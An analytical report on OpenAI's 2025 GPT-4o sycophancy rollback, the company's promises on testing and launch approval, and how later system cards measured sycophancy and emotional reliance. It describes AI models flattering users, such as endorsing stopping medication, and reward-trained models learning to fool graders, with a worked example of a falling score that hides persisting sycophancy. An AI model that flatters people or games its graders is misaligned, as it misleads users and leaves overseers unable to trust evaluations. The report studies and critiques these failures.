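# OpenAI's launch and evaluation promises after the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

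## The April 2025 update and what OpenAI promised

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In two posts, on 29 April and 2 May, the company explained what had happened and promised to change how it tests, approves and announces new versions of ChatGPT. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

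Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. In its second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the April version went beyond compliments, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a review of the episode by four former US government technologists, quotes the Spec's passage on feedback, which asks models to be a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that doles out praise.

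Sycophancy is hard to train away because people often like being agreed with. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic that used 266 common misconceptions to test preference models, programs that predict which of two answers a person would choose. The models often favoured a well-written answer that agreed with the misconception over one that corrected it. Training a chatbot on its users' approval therefore carries a known risk of making it sycophantic.

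### How OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models

OpenAI changes ChatGPT's models after launch, often without renaming them. By the end of April 2025, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, all aimed at the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI said it made each update by taking a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and training it further, a stage called post-training.

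Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal answers that people or existing models have written. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. OpenAI used several reward signals together, covering whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users liked it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves. Engineers usually tested many small adjustments to this training separately, then combined them in a single model and evaluated it.

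OpenAI then reviewed the candidate with offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed or simulated set of conversations before users see the model. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The company's own experts also talked to the model, in spot checks OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch what automated tests might miss. If the model still looked like an improvement, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, their choices between paired answers and their usage with everyone else's.

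Safety evaluations were the launch-blocking part of the review, meaning that a failure there was enough by itself to stop a release. For big launches, OpenAI described the safety work in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. The blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. Its newer tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception served mainly to track progress. Sycophancy fit none of these categories, since the user means no harm and the answer need not contain anything dangerous.

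### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Its *Model Release Notes* for that Friday list better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

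Complaints started at once. OpenAI spent two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts and found that the old one had told the model to adapt to the user over the course of the conversation. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It published the first post on Tuesday and the longer one on Friday 2 May.

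The public knows about the bad answers mostly from users' screenshots. One Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication, saying "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on that case, according to Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. Another Reddit user posted that ChatGPT had described a deliberately disgusting business idea as genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it. Willison (2025) chose this as his favourite example.

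The screenshots should be read with some caution. In one widely shared exchange, the model praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals for speaking the truth "so clearly and powerfully". VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) makes clear that the message was a test by a commentary account critical of AI, and an editor at The Verge who entered the same text got a more measured reply. These are weak grounds for doubting the whole complaint, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next and the editor may have tried after the Sunday fix. OpenAI never disputed the general pattern. But the screenshots cannot show how often the model behaved this way, and OpenAI published no rate.

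The rollback also left part of the problem in place. The fullest account of events inside the company is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI withdrew a version known internally as HH and went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman had written on X that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, says OpenAI went back to a version from November 2024, but OpenAI's own phrase, "the previous GPT‑4o version", fits the Times account better.

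### What went wrong in training

The April candidate combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had reason to think the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users also give it to answers that merely please them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

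A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anybody wanting a flatterer. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5; the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 80 per cent of the weight, the candid answer wins:

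0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, against 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

If the two signals carry equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. It takes the lead once the primary signal's share of the weight falls below 62.5 per cent. The primary signal itself is unchanged, but it has less influence, so training now favours flattery. Several small additions, each harmless alone, could together push the share below such a threshold. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the real signals' weights, so nobody outside the company can say how far the balance moved.

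OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. A few days earlier, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, had instead blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects". The system prompt probably did contribute, since OpenAI says that changing it quickly removed much of the damage. But the company replaced the whole model the next day, which suggests that the prompt was not the main fault. The Times reporters heard much the same explanation as the 2 May post gave, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked when it trained HH.

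Willison (2025), writing on the day the 2 May post came out, was surprised that OpenAI had collected thumbs data for years but seemed to be using it in this way for the first time. User approval in some form had, however, played a large part in GPT-4o well before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025, describes a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", which drew on the head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed its users millions of times a day. According to the report, some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because users liked the results. If the report is right, the thumbs signal in April added to an existing dependence on user approval, and removing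 it would not have ended that dependence.

### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its researchers were working on related issues, such as mirroring (copying a user's tone or views) and emotional reliance (OpenAI's name for unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT), but none of that work was part of the pre-launch checks yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, which makes the omission look worse.

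The tests that did exist gave good results, but the A/B test was especially poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the new model, and people liked the flattery. Thumbs-up ratings, which had rewarded agreeable answers in training, also improved the model's results in the trial. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's responses to those of the other candidates and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

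In the spot checks, some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between these subjective remarks and the positive metrics, and that it made the wrong choice by following the metrics.

The Times investigation describes a more specific warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's post says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result. The difference matters for OpenAI's promises. Better evaluations are the obvious remedy if testers had only a vague unease. But if they had identified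 sycophancy before launch, the company already had the information it needed, and the problem was who could stop the release.

Georgetown Law looks for causes in the departure of many safety staff during the previous year and in cuts to the time and resources for safety testing, which the Financial Times reported on 10 April. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions haste, and more days of testing would have helped little without a test for sycophancy, though they might have given the testers who disliked HH more time to make their case.

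### What OpenAI promised

The 2 May post lists six changes to the release process, and they differ a good deal in force.

The firmest promise concerns approval. OpenAI said that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns. It also said "we commit to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results look good. OpenAI faced almost exactly this choice in April and went ahead with the launch. Some testers had thought HH slightly off, while others were apparently content. OpenAI has now committed to "weighing" numbers against impressions, but it has not set a threshold for how many uneasy testers would block a launch. Whoever made the April decision could therefore make the same one again and say that they had weighed the evidence.

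OpenAI was nearly as definite about communication. It admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to "proactively communicate" about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates as it did for major launches. Later in the same post, OpenAI said that it would "try to communicate" even subtle changes that can meaningfully alter how people interact with ChatGPT. This second promise is weaker because it lets OpenAI judge which updates matter.

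OpenAI promised an opt-in alpha phase, in which volunteers would test a model before release and give direct feedback, but it qualified the promise twice: "In some cases, we plan on introducing" it. A single trial of a single model would satisfy that. The promise to value spot checks more is a statement of attitude. OpenAI wrote that such checks "should be valued more in final decision-making" but named no vote, veto or written record to put this into practice.

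Two of the six items deal with measurement. In one, OpenAI said that improving its offline evaluations and A/B experiments was important and that it was working to do so quickly, but it did not say what the improvements would be. In the other, it promised to better test whether its models follow the Model Spec in areas it was "not already accounting for". OpenAI made a clearer promise outside the list, in the passage on why the review failed: "we're integrating sycophancy evaluations into that process." Outsiders can check this promise if OpenAI publishes the results, as it later did with the sycophancy scores for GPT-5.

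The 29 April post had dealt more with training and users' choices. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, add guardrails for honesty, extend its evaluations to problems beyond sycophancy, and expand the ways for users to test models before deployment. It also promised to let users choose from several default personalities and influence a conversation through real-time feedback. It said only that it was "exploring" broader "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's defaults.

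Offering a choice of personalities is a concession to users, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's other promises. Someone who enjoys flattery can use the new controls to ask for more of it, and the controls would be working as OpenAI intended.

Neither post sets a deadline for these changes or names the person who approves a launch. In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the April update and what score would have counted as a failure. By then OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. Georgetown Law also quotes Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who told Fortune magazine that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

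### How to judge the promises

Each promise gets one of four verdicts. A promise is kept if public evidence shows that OpenAI fully did what it said. It is diluted if OpenAI did a weaker version. It is overtaken if later events made it moot. For example, the retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 made moot any promise to repair that model alone. A promise is unverifiable if outsiders would see the same thing whether or not OpenAI acted. Weakly worded promises are easier to keep, so "kept" means much less for the promise about the alpha phase than for the one about blocking launches.

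| Promise | Kept if | Diluted if | Overtaken if | Unverifiable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour problems can block a launch | OpenAI documents a behaviour review for each launch and acts on a bad result | It reports bad results but treats them as information only | Another body takes over the decision to release | OpenAI reveals neither the criteria nor the decisions |
| Opt-in alpha and wider user testing | Volunteers try at least one model before release and OpenAI collects their views | OpenAI picks the testers, or they start after the release | A different kind of trial replaces the alpha | Testing happens under secrecy |
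| More weight for spot checks | OpenAI shows that testers' objections changed a decision | Testers do more work but have no more say | Automated graders replace the testers | Only insiders know how the decision went |
| Better offline evaluations and A/B tests | New models come with sycophancy scores, and OpenAI describes A/B measures that can detect it | Only one of the two improves, or only major models get scores | Measurement on live traffic replaces both | OpenAI reports improvement without methods or results |
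| Better tests against the Model Spec | OpenAI publishes results for the Spec's rules on behaviour | The tests cover a few rules | OpenAI drops or rewrites the rules in question | OpenAI mentions tests but publishes no results |
| Announcing every update, with known limitations | Each update has a notice that describes the change and its faults | Notices appear without limitations, or only for some updates | OpenAI stops updating models between launches | Nobody outside can tell whether unannounced changes occurred |
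| More weight for long-term satisfaction | OpenAI discloses how it measures this and uses it in training | It measures long-term effects but does not train on them | A new training method does away with user ratings | The reward signals stay secret |
| More user control | Users can choose personalities and steer a conversation through real-time feedback | Only one of these arrives | A different system of personalisation replaces them | Hardly possible: users can see the controls |

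Public evidence of whether OpenAI blocks launches is bound to be thin, because the company can stop a release in private. If it never announces a cancelled launch, it may be that no model deserved cancelling, that a bad one was released anyway, or that the new rule worked and nobody mentioned it. Outsiders see a reversal only when the model has already reached users. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI noted that it was withdrawing a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. That version had been live for less than a week.

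The April update was one of many versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI's engineers built that spring. They narrowed these to a handful based on intelligence and safety scores, then tested that handful on users. The winner was known internally as HH, a name that became public only when employees talked to reporters seven months later. The Times account does not describe the strengths or weaknesses of the versions that lost.

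## Scoring sycophancy and emotional reliance before a release

OpenAI published the first results of the sycophancy test it had promised in May 2025 in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 7 August, and they were good. But it published no sycophancy score in the cards for the ChatGPT models that followed, from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. Those cards instead included results on emotional reliance and mental health, from tests that became more demanding over those months. The tests cover some of the worst things a flattering chatbot can do, but an answer can pass all of them and still be sycophantic.

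### How OpenAI scored GPT-5

GPT-5 was a group of models. Its fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o. Its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which works through a problem before answering, succeeded o3.

OpenAI explains its sycophancy test in a few sentences. It took conversations representative of ChatGPT's real traffic, looked at how the model answered, and gave the answers a score for their level of sycophancy. For the offline evaluation it used messages that could draw out a bad answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI called gpt-5-main "nearly 3x better" than GPT-4o, and the division bears that out:

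0.145 ÷ 0.052 = 2.8

The score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, a reduction of 64 per cent. The score for gpt-5-thinking was 72 per cent below GPT-4o's, but this is an odd comparison because gpt-5-thinking replaced o3, and OpenAI compares it with o3 elsewhere in the card. OpenAI published no sycophancy score for o3, so nobody outside the company can tell whether o3 users got a less sycophantic model in August.

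The card does not define the scale. A score of 0.145 could mean that a grader marked 14.5% of answers as sycophantic. It could also mean that nearly all the answers were mildly sycophantic and averaged 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users would notice the difference between occasional but serious sycophancy and constant mild sycophancy. OpenAI also left out the number of conversations, the margin of error, and who or what did the scoring.

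OpenAI compared GPT-5 with "the most recent GPT-4o model", which in August 2025 was no longer the version it had withdrawn in April, so the scores don't measure how sycophantic the April version was. They do suggest that GPT-4o still had a problem after the rollback. In the card, OpenAI noted that changing a system prompt, as it had done in April, affects a model's answers less than post-training does. For GPT-5, it dealt with sycophancy in post-training.

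### Training on the score

OpenAI also used the sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This makes sense as a remedy for the sycophancy in April's update, because training now targeted the problem directly. OpenAI did not publish the signal's weight, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would counteract a strong signal from users' ratings.

A score is less useful as a test, however, once a model has trained on it, because the model may do well simply from having practised on the same conversations. OpenAI did not say in the GPT-5 card whether it had kept the test conversations out of training, though it has been clear about this for other tests. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, warns that its tests for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in an email or a web page) came from the same data as the training, and so could not show how the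 model would handle new attacks. The cybersecurity tests in that card used data that did not overlap with the training set. By September 2026, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI was identifying which alignment tests it had built only after the model had finished training.

Fresh conversations would still leave another problem, which is that a model can learn the habits of its grader. Take an invented case. Out of 100 answers, 10 open with gushing praise and another 10 calmly endorse a bad idea. The grader catches 90 per cent of the gushing answers but only 20 per cent of the calm ones, so the score is:

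(10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 100 = 0.11

Training then cuts the gushing answers from 10 to 1 and leaves the calm endorsements alone. The new score is:

(1 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 100 = 0.029

The score has fallen by 74 per cent, but the number of sycophantic answers has fallen by only 45 per cent, from 20 to 11, so the score makes the model's improvement look much larger than it is. The remaining sycophancy is the kind that users find hardest to spot.

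OpenAI knows about this danger in general, and wrote in the GPT-5 card's section on deception that models may learn to "'trick' fallible graders" during reinforcement learning. It also compared its automated grader for factual errors with human judges, found 75 per cent agreement, and explained why it still trusted the grader. It reported no such check for sycophancy.

### What the online figures leave out

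Besides the offline score, OpenAI made a preliminary online measurement. It took a random sample of answers from early A/B tests of gpt-5-main and estimated how many were sycophantic. The prevalence of sycophantic answers was 69 per cent lower than for the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent lower among paid users.

The online figures are the better evidence, because real users wrote the messages and nobody had selected them to draw out bad answers. The falls are also close to the 64 per cent drop in the offline score, which would be surprising if GPT-5 had merely memorised the offline test. The online figures are less reassuring about the grader. If the same grader scored both sets of answers, it would also have missed online any type of sycophancy that it missed offline.

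OpenAI did not give the rate from which prevalence fell, and a fall of 69 per cent is compatible with very different outcomes. The starting rates in this table are invented:

| If GPT-4o's rate was | The rate for free users became | Sycophantic answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2% | 62,000 |
| 2% | 0.62% | 6,200 |
| 0.02% | 0.0062% | 62 |

GPT-5 still has a serious problem in the top row, while GPT-4o hardly had one in the bottom row. The figures also don't show that paid users ended up better off than free users. If sycophancy started at 4 per cent for paid users and 3 per cent for free users, the two falls would leave them at 1.0 and 0.93 per cent, so paid users would still get slightly more sycophancy despite their larger fall.

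An absolute rate of sycophancy depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between warmth and flattery, and readers could easily think it more exact than it is. A ratio is less affected, which is a fair reason to publish only the fall. But OpenAI has published absolute rates for behaviour that is just as hard to define. In December 2025 it reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had been deceptive in 1.6 per cent of real traffic, counting overconfidence as one form of deception. It got that number from A/B tests before the release, the same source it had used for sycophancy in August.

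### Sycophancy in later system cards

OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, as more conversational than its earlier chat model. A sycophancy score would have been especially useful because a similar change had gone wrong in April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) doesn't include one, and neither does the GPT-5.2 card from a month later. OpenAI promised fewer caveats and conversational dead ends with its next chat model, another change of tone, but its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no sycophancy score either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also lack one.

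| Model | Date of card | Sycophancy score | Emotional reliance and mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Offline and online | Promised for later |
| GPT-5, October update | October 2025 | None | Fixed conversations |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | None | Fixed conversations and early online measurements |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | None | Fixed conversations |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | March 2026 | None | Simulated users |
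| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | None | Simulated users and estimated rates in ordinary use |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | None | Simulated users |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | None | Simulated users |

In the much longer GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI does not discuss sycophancy under model safety, health or hallucinations. The card's alignment tests include checks of whether the model respects restrictions and whether it misreports its own work.

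OpenAI collects the cards on its *Deployment safety* site, where anyone can search them for a sycophancy score. In November 2026 the site also listed newer documents, including an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The gap in sycophancy scores from November 2025 to May 2026 does not show whether OpenAI has resumed reporting them since.

A new score would be hard to compare with the old ones unless OpenAI also reran GPT-5 on the new test. In the Astra card, OpenAI warned that its policies, graders and data change over time, and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. For example, on a test of whether models help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.837 in the GPT-5.4 card and 0.990 in the GPT-5.5 card, published seven weeks later.

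### Tests for emotional reliance and mental health

The tests OpenAI has published since GPT-5 stem from another promise. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said it was studying emotional dependency and mental distress, which it considered related to sycophancy, and intended to share reliable benchmarks. It was asking clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers for feedback on its definitions and methods. It said the work was hard because the cases seemed to be rare, though they mattered a great deal.

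OpenAI kept its promise less than three months later. On 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. On 27 October it published the test results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Two tests were new, one for emotional reliance and one called "mental health", which covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

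Both tests use a measure that OpenAI calls not_unsafe, the share of answers that an automated grader finds free of anything OpenAI's content policy forbids. Between the August and October versions of the default model, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health.

These gains are very large, but the choice of test cases probably makes them look larger than they were. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A model will always do poorly on a set of its own failures. If two equally good models each fail at random in one conversation out of ten, then on a set of the first model's failures, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.9. The August version did not score 0, and OpenAI had worked on these problems since then, so much of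 the improvement is surely real. OpenAI also reported that the update cut responses falling short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent, but this is another relative fall, and the addendum gives no starting rate.

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI made both tests part of its standard safety review before a release. The GPT-5.1 system card also describes the test conversations in more detail. They are typically very long, and OpenAI plants bad answers from older models in the earlier turns. The new model has to change course after "ChatGPT" has already behaved badly. This is a demanding test of whether a model can resist a pattern, and it is relevant to sycophancy because disagreeing with a user is awkward after pages of agreement.

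### Simulated users

One weakness of testing a model with a fixed conversation is that the user's messages stay the same whatever the model writes. In real use, a slightly indulgent answer may encourage someone to ask for more, and the next answer may go further. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI therefore introduced tests in which a simulated user replies to the model over a long conversation. The simulated user is realistic but tries to bring out bad behaviour. The tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI said they were particularly useful where models had come close to full marks on its older tests.

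OpenAI also changed how it scores the tests. In the older tests, the grader judges only the model's final answer, but with simulated users it judges every answer, and the score is the share that comply with the policy. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI tested retrospectively, scored 0.857 on emotional reliance and 0.753 on mental health. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.985 on both.

Scoring by message can make the results look better than scoring by conversation. Suppose that each conversation contains 20 answers and that 1.5 per cent of all answers break the policy. If the bad answers fall at random, the chance that a conversation has none is 0.985^20, or about 0.74, so about one conversation in four contains at least one violation. If the bad answers instead all come from conversations in which every answer breaks the policy, only 1.5 per cent of conversations are affected, but much more severely.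 OpenAI's score is 0.985 in both cases, even though the difference matters a great deal for someone who is becoming dependent on ChatGPT.

Scores on the newer tests may also be too close to the maximum to show further improvement. In the comparison that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both scored a perfect 1.000 on mental health. Either these models never broke the policy in long conversations with a hostile simulated user, or the simulated user was too easy to handle.

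For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added an estimate of how the model would behave in ordinary use. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed details that could identify the users, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used an automated grader to label the results. It estimated that 99.9904 per cent of the new model's answers would comply with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 99.9838 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. That is a fall from 162 violations per million answers to 96, or 41 per cent. Unlike GPT-5's sycophancy figures, these include the starting rate as well as the change. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI called the method experimental and said that its estimates sometimes had significant biases.

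OpenAI puts so much work into artificial tests for these problems because their rates are so low. At 162 violations per million, an A/B test that sampled 100,000 answers would find about 16, and chance alone could move that number between roughly 8 and 24. A new model would have to be much worse before anyone could be sure of the difference. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI warned that its online measurements of such rare cases had wide error bars. Sycophancy is probably much more common, and so easier to measure on real traffic. OpenAI reported a change in its prevalence from early A/B tests in August 2025.

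### How a sycophantic answer can pass

A hypothetical nurse with £60,000 in savings plans to resign and open a board-game café in a village of 900 people. Her forecast assumes 200 customers a day, more than a fifth of the village. She asks ChatGPT about the plan, and it answers that the idea is inspired, the figures look solid and most people never find the courage to follow a dream.

This answer is plainly sycophantic, because it flatters the nurse and leaves out the one fact she needed to hear. A grader like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5 should give it a bad score. Yet nothing in it falls under the policies that OpenAI describes for not_unsafe. It contains no hate, violence or sexual content and does not help anyone commit a crime. The nurse shows no sign of psychosis or mania, and ChatGPT has not encouraged her to depend on it, so the answer passes. If she returns with doubts 20 times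 and gets the same encouragement each time, the conversation scores a perfect 1.000.

The newer tests would apply if the story were slightly different. If she had mentioned that she had not slept for four nights and that fate had chosen her for this, the same reply could fail the mental health test. If ChatGPT had told her that she did not need to ask her husband because it understood her better, it could fail the emotional reliance test. The tests therefore cover sycophancy that involves mental illness or emotional reliance, but not most everyday sycophancy.

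OpenAI's deception measure might catch a few more cases. It counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning. If the model had written in its reasoning that the café would probably fail and then praised the plan anyway, a monitor reading that reasoning could flag the answer. But a sycophantic model's reasoning may not include the objection at all, and then the answer wouldn't misrepresent it.

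A similar gap appeared in the GPT-5.5 card, in a test of whether a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning what had influenced its answer. In one version, the possible influence was a patient's own diagnosis. The model's reasoning treated the patient's view warily, often raising the possibility that it was a trap, and did not visibly cite it as evidence. Yet the model became more likely to choose the patient's diagnosis as its final answer. OpenAI treated this as a loss of faithfulness in the model's reasoning and did not call it sycophancy. The patient may sometimes be right, but a sycophancy test should measure a model's tendency to move towards the user's opinion without acknowledging it.

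### Why the score may have disappeared

The more charitable explanation is that OpenAI moved on to more serious harms. The mental health test covers conversations like the most alarming ones that users reported in April 2025. Flattery may cost the nurse her savings, but it could do far more harm to someone in a manic episode. On this view, OpenAI began with a broad measure of tone, learned which cases did the most damage, and built better tests for those with clinicians' help.

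That explains the new tests well enough, but not why OpenAI dropped the old score, since a system card has room for both. OpenAI also usually gives a reason when it retires a test. In the GPT-5 card, it announced that it would soon stop publishing an older set of safety tests because its models passed nearly all of them. In the GPT-5.5 card it explained why it had removed two image tests, and in the Astra card why it had dropped two tests for prompt injection. It removed the sycophancy score without any such note. There is also no obvious technical obstacle. When OpenAI estimated rates in ordinary use for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it included deception, which is a fault of honesty and, like sycophancy, not a matter of forbidden content.

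None of this shows that OpenAI has stopped testing for sycophancy. In May 2025 it did not promise to publish the results every time. It described its safety measures for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5, which had included training against sycophancy. Researchers at the company may well have a sycophancy score for every model since. But OpenAI could have published the same cards if it had dropped the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did. From November 2025 to May 2026, the public could not see the one number that measured the fault OpenAI had apologised for.

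### Tests against the Model Spec

OpenAI also promised to improve its tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. The tests based on not_unsafe do little to fulfill that promise because they apply a different standard. The Spec's rule against sycophancy requires honest feedback, while the content policy behind not_unsafe only prohibits certain outputs, so the café answer complies with the policy even though it breaks the Spec.

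The GPT-5 sycophancy score came closest to a direct test of that rule, although OpenAI did not present it as one. The cards from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 Instant contain no comparable score. OpenAI does use the Spec in training. It taught GPT-6 Astra to understand the Spec by having it work through a large and varied set of examples, including some about signs of mental health problems. This shows what OpenAI wanted the model to learn, but it does not test whether the model learned it.

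The Astra card does include one set of tests that OpenAI explicitly ties to the Spec's principles for users under 18. OpenAI turned these principles into specific provisions in its safety policies, wrote difficult test conversations based on real traffic, and published scores in six categories, including emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six.

OpenAI could apply the same steps to the rule against sycophancy. It would have to define sycophancy precisely enough for a grader to recognise it, and collect conversations in which the answer that pleases the user differs from the one that helps them. It must have done some version of this in 2025 to produce the 0.052 figure. To make the result useful to outsiders, it would also need to explain the scale, keep the test conversations out of training, and run the previous model on the same set.

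## Testing on users before a release: ratings, A/B tests and volunteers

ChatGPT's users influence a new model in two ways before its release. Their ratings of earlier answers can help to train it, and the reactions of people who receive it in an A/B test help OpenAI decide whether to launch it. In April 2025 both favoured flattery. OpenAI then promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to improve its A/B tests and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model in an alpha phase before launch. It has improved the A/B tests by checking for harmful answers as well as user satisfaction, but it says the tests are small and reveal little about rare problems. Users' approval still seems to matter a great deal in training, and a general web search found no alpha phase for a ChatGPT model.

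### Long-term satisfaction

In its 4 August post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people left ChatGPT having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said it had "changed how we use feedback" after the April update and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it described neither the change nor the new measure.

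The one measure OpenAI names in the post is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But the flattering version of GPT-4o had done well in its A/B test partly because people were more likely to return to it. By this measure, ChatGPT is more useful to someone who talks to it every evening instead of seeing friends than to someone who uses it to recover a deposit from a landlord and then doesn't need it for a month.

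Long-term satisfaction is also much harder to train on than ratings, because reinforcement learning needs a score for a particular answer. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and applies to one answer. A user who regrets a business loan a year later may have read thousands of answers by then, and may never tell OpenAI. The company could survey people weeks after a conversation, or train a program to predict from an answer how the user will feel later. In the August post, OpenAI did not say whether it used either method or how much weight it gave the results.

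### User approval since the rollback

OpenAI has acknowledged one use of users' preferences in training since April. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model answers a message. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct.

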